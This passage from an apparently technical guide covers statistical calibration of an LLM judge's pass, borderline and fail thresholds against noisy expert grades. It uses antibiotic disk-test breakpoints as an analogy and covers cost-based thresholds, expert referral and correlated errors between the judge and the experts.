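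Readers of an evaluation usually care more about how the judge will perform than about the thresholds themselves. So the evaluator can keep the chosen pair of thresholds fixed, recalculate the classification probabilities in every round and report their range. In an earlier section, with 100 outputs graded twice, the judge's expected score at the fail boundary could be anywhere from 52.7 to 57.5. With a fail threshold of 54 and the judge's noise held at 9 points, the judge would fail between 44% and 65% of outputs exactly on the boundary.

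### Simulations against disagreement counting

DePalma tested whether the model finds better cut-offs than disagreement counting. He simulated 200 datasets of 1,000 strains for each of five true curves.

A direct comparison would have been unfair, because counting aims for agreement between the tests, while the matching loss aims for similar accuracy. DePalma therefore replaced the matching loss with a target closer to that of counting, something Craig and Qi had not done in their own comparisons. For each strain, he calculated

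P(both tests right) = P(dilution test right) × P(disk test right)

and looked for the cut-offs that made its average over all strains as high as possible. Multiplying the two probabilities assumes conditional independence.

| True curve | Best cut-offs (mm) | Both tests right | Best cut-offs with 50% more noise | Both tests right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 27, 32 | 80.3% | 25, 30 | 75.9% |
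| Symmetrical logistic | 18, 23 | 81.6% | 16, 21 | 77.0% |
| Four-parameter logistic | 22, 28 | 86.9% | 21, 26 | 83.2% |
| First irregular curve | 26, 31 | 84.3% | 26, 31 | 80.6% |
| Second irregular curve | 16, 22 | 87.0% | 17, 22 | 83.5% |

The spline model found the exact best cut-offs in about 90% of datasets for the first two curves, and came within 1 mm of the best cut-offs in almost every dataset for all five curves. The cut-offs from counting varied widely and were rarely within 1 mm of the best ones. When DePalma raised the noise of both tests by 50%, counting did considerably worse, while the model's results hardly changed.

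As in the later simulations by DePalma and Craig, the set-up favoured the model, and the fitting program was given even the higher noise levels. DePalma's version of counting also penalized very major and major errors more heavily than minor ones, whereas his target treated all errors alike. This difference in weighting could explain why counting was consistently off in one direction, but not why its cut-offs varied so much between datasets.

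The results on real strains were less one-sided. For ciprofloxacin and *Salmonella*, the spline gave a 65% probability to thresholds of 22 and 31 mm and 35% to 22 and 32 mm. The logistic model split its probability between the same two pairs. DePalma also repeated the counting method on resampled data. It was fairly stable, choosing 20 and 29 mm in 74% of the resampled datasets, but these thresholds were each 2 mm lower than the spline's most probable pair. For ertapenem the counting method was less stable, choosing its most frequent pair in only 44% of the resampled datasets.

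DePalma's simulations show that a model can hit a given target more reliably than counting can, but not that the target is a good one. In the running example, maximizing the probability that both tests are right gives thresholds of about 28 and 61, the same as counting disagreements in an unlimited calibration set, so the judge would again miss about half of the true fails. An evaluator who fits the full model and then optimizes agreement therefore loses much of the benefit of fitting it.

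### What the matching loss leaves out

The matching loss sets a low bar if the experts are unreliable. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, agreement between psychiatrists was well below 0.40, which researchers usually consider the minimum. If graders in the running example were as inconsistent, with a pooled correlation of 0.27, grader noise would have a standard deviation of about 2 grades instead of 0.7. A single expert would recognize only 39% of outputs with a severity of 3.5 and would miss 22% of those with a severity of 6. A judge that did equally badly would have a matching loss of zero.

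The evaluator can set a stricter standard by comparing the judge with the average of a panel. In the running example, averaging four experts' unrounded grades would halve the noise, and the panel would be right 92% of the time at severities of 2 and 5 and more than 99% of the time at 3.5. With thresholds of 30 and 54, the judge's accuracy would be about 18 percentage points lower than the panel's at all three severities. Moving the thresholds could not close this gap, because it comes from the judge's noise. The evaluator would have to improve the judge, for example by averaging several runs if most of its noise varies between runs.

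The loss also doesn't depend on which wrong class an output is put in. If an output has a severity of 5, classifying it as borderline adds as much to the loss as classifying it as a pass, although a developer may send borderline outputs to a clinician and never look at the passes again. This matters little in the running example, because the borderline range is 24 points wide and the judge would pass fewer than 1 in 2,000 such outputs. If the judge's noise were 18 points instead of 9, the judge would pass about 5% of them.

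The matching loss also counts false passes and false fails equally. When the judge in the study by Bentley and colleagues disagreed with the clinicians, it most often gave a rating of high potential for harm where they gave a rating of best practice. Many developers would prefer such a judge to one that made the opposite mistake equally often, but the loss can't reflect that preference.

Rare severe outputs have little influence on the result because each severity is weighted by how common it is. In the running example, a severity of 3.5 is about 21 times as common as a severity of 6, so the same shortfall counts about 21 times as much at 3.5. With thresholds of 30 and 54, truly failing outputs make up 10.6% of all outputs but contribute only about 4% of the loss, while borderline outputs contribute about 80%. As an alternative, DePalma suggests giving more weight to strains near the intermediate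 range. A safety evaluator could instead give more weight to severe outputs.

Finally, minimizing a loss always produces a pair of thresholds, even when the cheap test isn't good enough to use. *Development of disk diffusion susceptibility test methods for Aerococcus spp* set no disk cut-offs for the drug ceftriaxone, after the disk test with the candidate cut-offs called 3 of the 9 most resistant strains susceptible. An AI developer should decide in advance how large a shortfall would rule the judge out.

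### Setting thresholds from costs

Stating what each mistake costs deals with several of these problems at once. Suppose that a developer has to pass or fail every output, and that only truly failing outputs ought to fail. Borderline outputs then count as passes, and failing one of them counts as a false fail. Let *p* be the probability that an output with a given judge score is truly a fail. The expected costs are

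cost of passing it = *p* × price of a false pass

cost of failing it = (1 − *p*) × price of a false fail

Failing the output is cheaper when

*p* > price of a false fail / (price of a false pass + price of a false fail)

If a false pass and a false fail are equally bad, the developer should fail outputs that are more likely than not to be true fails. If a false pass is ten times as bad as a false fail, the developer should fail any output with a probability above 1/11, or about 9%, of being a true fail.

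The fitted model converts these probabilities into judge scores. In the running example, outputs with score *j* have a mean true severity of 0.84 + 0.06*j*, with a standard deviation of 0.64. At a score of 54, the mean is 4.08 and the probability of a true fail is 25%. That probability is 50% at a score of 61 and 9% at 47. Treating a false pass as ten times as bad as a false fail, instead of equally bad, therefore lowers the pass cut-off from 61 to 47. The judge would then catch 91% of true fails instead of 49%, but it would fail 26% of all outputs instead of 7%.

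To allow for uncertainty about the curve, the evaluator can average *p* over all the sampling rounds before applying the rule.

Medicine has used this reasoning for decades. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to work by Ledley and Lusted in 1959, and notes that a low probability can still mean high risk if missing a case would have very serious consequences. Developers should, however, apply the weights for each kind of error outside the judge rather than in its prompt. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) studies the same two-way choice with stated penalties and reports that language models fail at it without special training.

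The main difficulty is agreeing on how heavily to weigh each kind of error. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of donor kidney allocation, reports results for seven cost ratios from 0.1 to 9, fixed in advance. A safety developer could do the same and show how the thresholds change. *StateComp* (2026), which concerns how AI agents compress their history, proves the same cost rule but chooses its settings with validation data instead of assuming a cost ratio.

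Choosing thresholds implies a judgment about how harmful each kind of error is, even if the developer never states one. *Evaluation of piperacillin-tazobactam disks using contemporary Enterobacterales isolates* compared CLSI's cut-offs with a pair that dBETS had found by counting disagreements. Lowering the susceptible cut-off from 25 to 24 mm reduced the number of minor errors in 300 readings from 95 to 74, but added one very major error, in which a resistant strain is called susceptible. On these data, the change is worthwhile only if that one error does less harm than 21 minor errors.

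Some developers may find it easier to limit an error rate than to put a number on how bad each kind of error is. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) separately reports the share of attacks that a judge misses and the share of harmless requests that it lets through. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) uses the false omission rate, which is the share of passing items that are true failures. This rate describes what users will encounter, but it depends on how common failures are. A model that rarely fails can therefore have a low false omission rate even if the judge misses most of its failures.

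### Borderline as a referral to experts

A borderline category is most useful if it leads to a different action, such as sending the output to an expert. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) follows this approach with a judge that accepts answers when it is confident and escalates them when it is unsure. Referral adds a third price to the calculation, and the developer chooses the cheapest of the three options:

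- pass the output if *p* × price of a false pass is below the price of a referral;
- fail it if (1 − *p*) × price of a false fail is below the price of a referral;
- refer it otherwise.

The developer should never refer anything if the loss from a referral is greater than the expected loss from passing or failing at the point where those two are equal. This limit is 0.5 when each mistake has a loss of 1, and 10/11, or about 0.91, when the losses are 10 and 1.

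In the next table, the penalty is 1 for a false fail and 0.2 for a referral. The fail threshold is 70 in every row because it depends only on those two penalties.

| Price of a false pass | Pass below | Refer | Outputs referred | False passes per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 52–70 | 15% | 22 |
| 3 | 45 | 45–70 | 27% | 7 |
| 10 | 39 | 39–70 | 40% | 2 |

Weighting a false pass ten times as heavily as a false fail moves the pass threshold from 52 to 39. This cuts false passes by more than 90%, but experts have to read 40% of all outputs. The matching loss doesn't include the experts' time, and its thresholds of 30 and 54 would send them even more, since 49% of outputs would be borderline.

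If experts can read only 10% of outputs, the developer can raise the penalty for a referral in the calculation until the judge refers only 10%. With a penalty of 10 for a false pass, this happens at a referral penalty of about 0.8. The judge then passes outputs scoring below 46, refers those from 46 to 52 and fails the rest. Raising the referral penalty narrows the referral range from both sides towards 47, the score at which passing and failing have the same expected penalty and an expert's opinion is most valuable. Limiting referrals to 10% also raises false passes from 2 to 8 per 1,000 outputs, and the false omission rate from 0.3% to 1.1%.

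These figures assume that experts grade every referred case correctly. If they don't, the penalty for a referral has to include the expected penalty for their mistakes. Suppose one expert's grade decides the result for an output with a judge score of 54. There is an 8% chance that the output is a true fail and the expert passes it, and a 15% chance that it isn't a fail and the expert fails it. With penalties of 10 for a false pass, 1 for a false fail and 0.20 for the referral itself, referring the output has an expected penalty of 0.79 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.14, compared with 0.75 for failing it without a referral.

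When false passes are weighted this heavily, referring an output to a single expert who applies the usual cut-off can therefore be worse than not referring it. To avoid this, the developer can either make the expert's cut-off stricter too, for instance by failing referred outputs graded 4 or higher, or combine the expert's grade with the judge's score to update *p* and apply the cost rule again.

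Whether a referral category is worthwhile depends on the penalties assumed for each outcome. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studied LLM judges that may decline to decide whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. Its safety-critical scoring gave a penalty of 1 point for declining, 8 for a wrong verdict, and 12 for a one-sided verdict on conflicting evidence. Under such penalties, a judge scored better with an added layer that controlled when it could commit to a verdict. When the two kinds of wrong verdict carried the same penalty, this advantage disappeared on one of the datasets, because the judge without the layer gave more verdicts.

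## When the judge and the experts make related errors

The model multiplies the probability of the expert's grade by the probability of the judge's score, which is correct only if the two are independent given the true severity. If the judge and the experts tend to make the same mistakes, some of their agreement comes from those mistakes. The model treats all their agreement as evidence that the judge's score follows severity, so its curve is too steep and its fail threshold too high.

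The method is therefore exact only if the judge's and experts' errors are conditionally independent. A weak correlation between the errors does little damage, but a strong one can make the corrected thresholds worse than those from a regression that ignores grader noise. The calibration set usually cannot show how strong the correlation is.

### Four causes

If experts see the judge's score before grading, the judge's noise can enter their grades. An expert hesitating between a 4 and a 5 will probably choose the 5 if the screen shows a judge score of 70. This can happen even when the score is hidden, for example if the experts know that the judge flagged everything in their queue.

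A judge can also learn the experts' errors. If the developer fine-tunes the judge on the grades in the calibration set, or keeps whichever prompt agrees with them best, the judge learns some of the noise in those grades as well as the severity of the outputs. That noise won't recur in new grades, so the judge will be less accurate on new outputs than the calibration set suggests. Training on the same experts' grades of other outputs is less harmful. The judge may still learn an expert's consistent habits, such as leniency towards replies with a disclaimer, but it can't learn the noise in the calibration grades.

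The third cause is using a single sample of behaviour to estimate something broader, such as how harmful a chatbot's replies to a prompt usually are. If the sampled reply happens to be unusually harmful, the expert and the judge will both overestimate the usual harm. This error does not arise if the evaluator only wants to grade that reply.

A similar problem arises in antibiotic testing. For *Development of disk diffusion susceptibility test methods for Aerococcus spp*, the laboratory prepared one suspension of each strain and used it for both the disk test and the inhibitory concentration test. A suspension with too many bacteria raises the inhibitory concentration and shrinks the clear zone around the disk, so both tests make the strain look more resistant than it is. Sharing the suspension reduces disagreements between the tests, which makes the disk test look better under the counting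 method. The effect may be small. When the laboratory grew ten strains on two brands of plate, one brand gave visibly heavier growth, but the median zones differed by no more than 1 mm. However, that comparison covered only the disk test and varied the plate, not the suspension.

The experts and the judge may make the same errors because they follow the same flawed rubric or because the same fluent text misleads them. For example, a hurried clinician and a language model can both mistake a dangerous dose for competent advice when it appears in a calm, well-organized reply. Fresh samples and separate training data do not remove these errors, which come from the rubric or the text itself.

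### The effect on the slope and the thresholds

With a straight-line curve, the covariance between grades and judge scores has two parts:

covariance of grade and judge score = slope × variance of true severity + covariance of the errors

A model that assumes independence takes the second part to be zero. It divides the whole covariance by the variance of true severity, which gives

estimated slope = true slope + covariance of the errors / variance of true severity

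In the running example, suppose the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Their covariance is then 0.5 × 0.7 × 9 = 3.15, which raises the estimated slope by 3.15 / 1.44 = 2.19, from 12 to 14.19 points per grade. The line still passes through the averages, a severity of 3 and a score of 36, so the fail threshold rises from 54 to 36 + 14.19 × 1.5 = 57.3. An output with a severity of 5 has an expected score of 60, and the probability that the judge fails it drops from 0.75 to 0.62.

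| Correlation of errors | Estimated slope | Fail threshold | Chance of failing an output of severity 5 | Apparent judge noise (SD) | Fail threshold from plain regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 54.0 | 0.75 | 9.0 | 49.4 |
| 0.1 | 12.4 | 54.7 | 0.72 | 8.1 | 49.9 |
| 0.25 | 13.1 | 55.6 | 0.69 | 6.4 | 50.7 |
| 0.5 | 14.2 | 57.3 | 0.62 | None | 51.9 |

The last column shows the ordinary regression of judge scores on grades, whose slope is too shallow because it ignores grader noise. Related errors make the slope steeper, so the two biases partly cancel. At a correlation of 0.5, the ordinary regression misses the correct threshold by 2.1 points, while the corrected model, which accounts for grader noise but assumes independent errors, misses it by 3.3. The two methods are equally accurate at a correlation of about 0.4, and above that the ordinary regression is more accurate.

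The fifth column contains a possible warning sign. As the estimated slope gets steeper, the model attributes more of the variance in judge scores to severity and less to the judge's noise. At a correlation of 0.5, it attributes none to noise. If the model estimates less judge noise than reruns of the judge show, the cause may be related errors or, as described earlier, too high a figure for grader noise.

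The size of the error depends on its cause. Suppose experts see the judge's score and move their grades 30% of the way towards it. This also makes two experts who see the same score agree more with each other, so the noise in their grades appears to be 0.49 instead of 0.7. With a noise of 0.49, the model gives a fail threshold of 55.4. If the evaluator instead uses 0.7 from an earlier study in which experts graded blind, the threshold rises to 59.3.

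If the judge has learned half of each expert's error on the calibration outputs, the error covariance is 0.5 × 12 × 0.49 = 2.94, so the fail threshold is 57.1.

The effect is largest when the evaluator uses a single reply to represent each prompt. In an earlier section, the variance in severity was 0.94 between prompts and 0.50 between replies to the same prompt. If the evaluator wants the prompt's average severity, the 0.50 counts as error in both the grade and the judge score. The error covariance is then 12 × 0.50 = 6, and the slope formula gives 12 + 6 / 0.94 = 18.4. A slope that steep would account for more variance than the judge's scores contain, so a fitted model could not reproduce it, and the model's other estimates would be distorted.

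Related errors also make expert review less useful as a second check. With a fail threshold of 54, the judge misses about 25% of outputs with a severity of 5, and a single expert misses about 24%. If their errors are independent, 6% of these outputs get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 12% get past both, so the expert misses nearly half of the failures that the judge missed.

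### The likelihood with correlated errors

The model can allow for a correlation if the evaluator knows its size. For each possible severity, it first calculates the probability of the judge's score as before. The difference between that score and its expected value then gives some information about the expert's error. With correlation *ρ*, and ignoring the rounding of the judge's score, the expert's noise has

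mean = *ρ* × (0.7 / 9) × (judge score − *g*(severity))

standard deviation = 0.7 × √(1 − *ρ*²)

The likelihood is the probability of the judge's score times the probability of the expert's grade under this adjusted noise.

The earlier output had an expert grade of 4 and a judge score of 47. If its severity is 3.0, the expected judge score is 36, so the judge scored it 11 points too high. If the judge's and expert's errors have a correlation of 0.5, the expert's error then has a mean of 0.43 grades, and the probability of a grade of 4 rises from 0.22 to 0.41. At a severity of 3.8, the judge's score is only 1.4 points too high, and the probability rises from 0.51 to 0.58. The correlation therefore reduces how much more likely the two scores are at 3.8 than at 3.0, from 4.8 times to 2.9 times. Agreement between the judge and the expert is weaker evidence about severity when both might be wrong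 for the same reason.

### Why one grade and one score per output are not enough

If the judge's errors are independent of the experts' errors, we can work out the slope and the judge's noise from the scores once we know the grader noise. If the errors are correlated, the correlation is another unknown, so knowing the grader noise is no longer enough.

As a result, very different judges can produce the same data. The original judge has a slope of 12, a noise of 9 points and errors independent of the experts'. A judge with a slope of 8.8, a noise of 13.3 points and an error correlation of 0.5 would produce the same means, variances and covariance. The correct fail threshold would be 54 for the first judge and 49 for the second. More outputs of the same kind would not distinguish the two judges.

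### What repeats can identify

Repeated readings of the same output can help estimate how strongly the judge's and experts' errors are correlated, provided the related errors change from one pair of readings to the next. Suppose two experts grade the same output, each after seeing a different run of the judge. The output's severity is the same both times, so it cancels when we subtract one grade from the other and one judge score from the other. If the experts' grades were independent of the scores they saw, these two differences would be uncorrelated. If not, the correlation between the differences estimates the correlation between the errors. With 100 outputs and an estimate of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from 0.34 to 0.63.

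The same comparison works for the other causes if the evaluator repeats whatever the two readings share. A microbiologist would prepare two suspensions of each strain and run both tests on each. To measure how unrepresentative a single reply to a prompt can be, an evaluator would collect two replies to each prompt and have the expert and the judge score both.

If the judge was trained on the calibration grades, the evaluator needs a second expert whose grades were not used in training. In the example where the judge has learned half of the first expert's error, its scores have a covariance of 20.2 with that expert's grades and 17.3 with the second expert's. Dividing 17.3 by 1.44 gives the correct slope of 12. The covariances can also differ because one expert uses a wider range of grades, so the evaluator should compare the spread of the two experts' grades too.

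### Errors that every grader shares

Repeated grading cannot reveal an error that every expert makes about the same text. Suppose a calm tone leads all of them to grade a reply containing a dangerous dose 0.8 too low. A toxicologist with a reference book would give it a 5, but the panel's grades average 4.2, so 4.2 counts as the reply's true severity. Adding experts would only make the estimate of that average more precise.

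Under the model, the experts have made no error here, so the judge's error has no expert error to correlate with. If the tone misleads the judge too, the reply lies close to the curve, and the calibrated judge will usually rate it borderline, as the panel does.

When the judge and all the experts make the same error, only evidence from outside the panel can reveal it. An evaluator could check doses against a pharmacy reference, recruit experts from another profession, or have a small group examine selected outputs for much longer than the panel did. If only some of the experts make the error, it shows up as disagreement within the panel.

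### Experience with medical tests

Medical statisticians have studied the same problem for decades, mostly with yes-or-no tests for diseases that no test detects perfectly. Pamela Vacek showed in 1985 that two tests appear more accurate than they are if they tend to make the same mistakes and the analyst assumes they don't.

The matrix correction for imperfect experts from *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* has the same weakness. In the earlier example, the judge and the experts each catch 90% of the failures. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same 1% of the failures and wrongly fail the same 0.2% of the passing outputs. If the real figures are 2% and 0.5%, the correction estimates the judge's sensitivity at 0.94 instead of 0.90. If they are 5% and 2%, the estimate is 1.14, which is impossible, so the evaluator can at least see that something is wrong.

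Dependence between the judge's errors and the experts' errors is hard to detect from the test results alone. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that a wrong assumption about dependence can bias the estimated sensitivity, specificity and disease rate, and that with few tests, models with different kinds of dependence may fit the data equally well.

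*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) measured how well the usual checks detect related errors. The study simulated four tests, two of which made related errors in people with the disease, and fitted a model that assumed independence. It used 1,000 datasets for each of 504 combinations of settings. The checks found some sign of poor fit in 65–74% of datasets, but they identified the related pair in only 10–12% and wrongly pointed to the other two tests in 50–65%. The model typically overestimated the sensitivity of the related tests, with a median bias of 0.094.

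The data may not contain enough information to estimate a term for the dependence. Three yes-or-no tests provide seven independent proportions, exactly enough to estimate the disease rate and two error rates per test. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, note that adding a dependence term can leave the model without a unique solution. According to *Bayesian approaches to modeling the conditional dependence between multiple diagnostic tests* (2001), classical methods need results from at least four tests. The paper uses a Bayesian approach, which can draw on prior knowledge when there are fewer tests, such as the two in a calibration study with one judge and one expert.

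Other results are more reassuring. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) considered dependence caused by a patient characteristic that affects both tests. Ignoring this dependence generally caused little bias, even when the characteristic had a moderate effect, and a model with a covariance term worked well when there was bias. *Biomarker accuracy estimation allowing for conditional dependence* found that assuming independence caused bias in simulations but made no marked difference in its case studies, including one on Alzheimer's disease, even though some of the tests were dependent.

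Trusting the reference completely may be worse than assuming that errors are independent. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated five tests on 500 people. In some scenarios, four of the tests made related errors. Assuming independence biased the results when errors were related. Treating the fifth test as perfect biased the results in every scenario and underestimated the specificity of the other four by at least 10%. They recommend allowing for dependence even when researchers are unsure it exists, because doing so reduced precision very little. However, five tests gave them far more information about the dependence than a judge and one expert provide.

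These studies probably overstate the problem for an errors-in-variables model. Keddie and colleagues name one cause of dependence between tests, which is that advanced disease is easier for every test to detect, and an errors-in-variables model already accounts for this.

### Why more judges do not solve the problem

The errors that models share, mentioned earlier, severely limit how well a cheap panel of different models can replace the missing experts.

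Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority verdict of 100 people. Kohli calculated how strongly the models' errors correlated and converted the result into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = judges / (1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation)

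The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. With the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

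After Kohli grouped the items by how much people disagreed about them, shared difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of the gap between 72% and 94%. Rewording the prompt or changing the temperature made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated. Choosing judges from different developers helped less than Anand's results suggest. The average correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different ones, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different developers.

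Kohli estimates that panels of people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. This comparison favours people, because their labels also determined the correct answers and the calculation treats all annotators as interchangeable. The tasks were classification and preference judgments, not severity grading. If nine severity judges had equally correlated errors, averaging them would reduce noise from 9 points to 6.1, compared with 3 for independent judges.

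Three judges can in principle estimate a failure rate without any human labels. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, give the equations for yes-or-no verdicts. Let *f* be the failure rate and *J* each judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. If the judges' errors are independent, then

covariance of two judges' verdicts = *f*(1 − *f*) × *J*₁ × *J*₂

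three-way moment = *f*(1 − *f*)(1 − 2*f*) × *J*₁ × *J*₂ × *J*₃

The three-way moment is the average product of the three judges' deviations from their own flag rates. Together with the three pairwise covariances, it gives four equations for four unknowns, the three *J* values and the failure rate. For example, if each *J* is 0.75 and 10% of outputs fail, the covariances are 0.0506, the three-way moment is 0.0304, and the equations give the correct failure rate of 10%. But if two of the judges share errors that add 0.02 to their covariance among both failing and passing outputs, the equations give 12.6%.

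Ameur and colleagues therefore propose reporting a range. The evaluator sets a limit on how far shared errors could have moved the four observed quantities, then finds every success rate compatible with that limit. In a simulation where the true success rate was 0.525, assuming independence gave an estimate of 0.502. A limit half as large as the actual dependence gave a range of 0.457 to 0.547, and a limit matching it gave 0.413 to 0.597. Both ranges contained the true rate, but the second is too wide to be very useful.

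The limit has to come from human labels, from tests that deliberately alter the outputs, or from a range fixed in advance, not from the judges' own verdicts. In another simulation, Ameur and colleagues increased the dependence, and the average error of the three-judge estimate rose from 0.009 to 0.034. The error of an estimate based on a random human audit of 10% of cases never exceeded 0.010.

### Repeated agreement can increase confidence in a wrong answer

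In *JABER*, Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) study what happens when a system keeps collecting opinions on a label. Their model allows for cues, such as a response's length, its position or which model wrote it, that can push successive reviewers towards the same wrong answer.

Suppose each reviewer has a 73% chance of supporting a correct label and a 27% chance of supporting a wrong one, but a shared bias raises the second figure to 73% as well. The label has an even chance of being correct before the review, and 15 of 20 reviewers support it. A calculation that assumes the reviewers are independent multiplies the odds by 2.7 for each supporter and divides them by 2.7 for each opponent, which gives a probability above 99.99% that the label is correct.

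If there was a 30% chance of a shared bias to begin with, the label has only about a 70% chance of being correct. Either it is correct and there is no bias, or it is wrong and the bias supports it, and the pattern of votes would be the same in both cases. Yang and colleagues prove that further reviews of this kind don't change the odds between the two explanations. However, a new, independently assigned label does provide information if the bias affects it differently from a review of the old label.

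In the simulations, the benefit of allowing for bias depended on the cost of mistakes. When a wrong label cost 80 times as much as a review, a method that assumed independence accepted a wrong label in 15.2% of cases in one setting, compared with 4.5% for JABER. When a wrong label cost 20 times as much, JABER accepted more wrong labels than that method (26.4% compared with 22.1%) because it spent less on reviews. The simulations also gave JABER the strength of each bias, which someone evaluating a new judge would not know.

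The result is a reason not to treat agreement among judges and experts as proof of an output's severity during calibration. If they agree on a long, polished reply, one grade from someone using a different rubric can be more informative than ten additional grades under the same rubric.

### Preventing related errors and allowing for the rest

Preventing related errors is better than modeling them, and the easiest way to prevent them is to hide the judge's score, explanation and category from the experts. If the evaluator used judge scores to oversample borderline outputs, the experts should receive the outputs in random order, so that they can't infer anything about the scores from the order.

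If experts have already seen the scores, the evaluator can run the judge again and calibrate on the new scores. In the earlier example, where experts moved 30% of the way towards the judge's score, this changes the fail threshold from 55.4 to 53.4. The new threshold is still slightly wrong, because two experts who saw the same score share its error, and the model counts that shared error as severity. Rerunning the judge also does not remove any error that the judge repeats on every run and the experts have copied.

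The next step is to keep training and calibration grades apart. The calibration set should exclude outputs that the developer used to fine-tune the judge, choose its prompt or supply worked examples, and preferably other outputs from the same scenarios. If grades are too scarce for this, the developer can divide them into five parts, train a judge on four and use it to score the outputs in the fifth, repeating the process until every part has been scored. Each output's score then comes from a judge developed without its grade. The final judge, trained on all five parts, will differ a little from the five that produced the scores.

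If the unit is a prompt or a whole model, the experts and the judge should grade separate samples of its behaviour. In the example with one reply per prompt, giving the experts one reply and the judge another lowers the covariance from 17.28 to 12 × 0.94 = 11.28. Dividing by the variance between prompts, 0.94, gives the correct slope of 12. The judge's scores will scatter more widely around the line, so the evaluator will need more prompts for the same precision.

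When a shared rubric or persuasive text leads the judge and the experts to make related errors, at least some outputs need better labels. A summary by the NIH, the US medical research agency, describes a follow-up study in which Albert and Dodd obtained results from a perfect test for a fraction of cases. Having those results for even a small percentage of cases made the estimated error rates insensitive to the assumed dependence between errors. Safety evaluation has no perfect test, but a subset of outputs that specialists have checked against outside facts could serve a similar purpose.

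Some correlation may remain after all this, so the evaluator should refit the model for several assumed values of the correlation and report how far the thresholds move. In the next table, the grader noise is 0.7 and the scores have the same means, variances and covariance as in the running example, so every row fits the data equally well.

| Assumed correlation | Pass threshold | Fail threshold | Judge noise (SD) | Chance of failing an output of severity 5, with the threshold at 54 |
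|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 29.6 | 55.3 | 7.1 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 30.0 | 54.0 | 9.0 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 30.2 | 53.3 | 9.9 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 30.7 | 52.0 | 11.2 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 31.6 | 49.1 | 13.3 | 0.49 |

The correlation between the errors is more likely to be positive, though it could be negative if experts distrust the judge and grade against it. The correlation hardly changes the pass threshold, because that threshold is close to the average severity, where the line pivots. It changes the fail threshold much more. If the correlation is 0.5 and the developer keeps the fail threshold at 54, the judge will miss about half of the outputs with a severity of 5.

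In a Bayesian model, the evaluator can give the correlation a prior, such as one that treats every value from 0 to 0.5 as equally likely. The intervals around the thresholds then widen to include this uncertainty. With one grade and one score per output, the data will barely change the prior, so the evaluator should report it with the result and explain where the range came from. If nothing outside the calibration set supports a particular range, it is more honest to publish the whole table, much as Ameur and colleagues recommend for panels of judges.

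A developer mainly worried about missed failures can choose the threshold from the most pessimistic plausible row. Lowering the fail threshold from 54 to 49.1 raises the share of outputs the judge fails from 14.5% to about 22%. These percentages depend only on the judge's observed scores, not on the true correlation, so the developer can decide whether the extra false fails are acceptable before settling on a range.

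## Checking the thresholds and applying them to a new model

The calibration set often doesn't reveal related errors between the judge and the experts, but it does reveal many other mistakes in a fitted model. The evaluator should check for these other mistakes before using the thresholds, and again before applying the thresholds to a new model, because the judge may score the new model's outputs differently.

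### Simulating data from the fitted model

A posterior predictive check compares the real calibration set with artificial ones that the fitted model generates. To make one artificial set, the evaluator takes the curve, severity distribution and noise levels from one round of sampling and draws a severity for each output. The evaluator then adds both kinds of noise, rounds the scores and sorts them into categories. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much each cell of the three-by-three table varies by chance.

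Suppose the calibration set has 500 outputs and the fitted model is the one from the running example, with thresholds of 30 and 54. The table covers the outputs that the expert failed. For simplicity, the curve and noise levels stay fixed.

| Judge's verdict | Expected | Range in 95% of simulated sets | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 1.4 | 0–4 | 6 |
| Borderline | 30 | 20–41 | 27 |
| Fail | 39 | 27–50 | 37 |

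Only about 3 in 1,000 simulated sets contain six or more outputs that the expert fails and the judge passes. The other two counts look normal, so the evaluator should read those six outputs. They may all contain the same kind of harm, which the judge misses.

*Bayesian Workflow* (2020) recommends "severe tests", which are checks that will probably fail if the model would mislead us about the questions we care about most. For a safety evaluator, the number of false passes is such a test, but the correlation between grades and judge scores is not, because the parameters were fitted to reproduce it. These checks also rarely reveal a wrong figure for grader noise.

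The evaluator should also plot the simulated scores against the real ones. *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (2025) treats data with many distinct values separately from data with few, so a judge's 101 possible scores and an expert's seven grades need different plots. Many judges give round numbers more often than other numbers. If a judge gives 55 very often and 54 almost never, moving the fail threshold from 55 to 56 changes the verdict on many outputs, although the smooth model predicts that few would change.

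### Predicting agreement with fresh grades

A harder test uses outputs that were not used in the fitting. The evaluator first records the agreement the model predicts, then has experts grade the outputs without seeing the judge's scores, and compares the predicted agreement with the actual agreement.

In the running example, the judge and a single expert should agree on 65.2% of outputs. With 200 fresh outputs, the observed figure could range from about 59% to 72% by chance. A lower figure means the thresholds work less well than the model predicts. A much higher one, such as 80%, is also a warning, because two noisy readings should not agree that often unless one has influenced the other.

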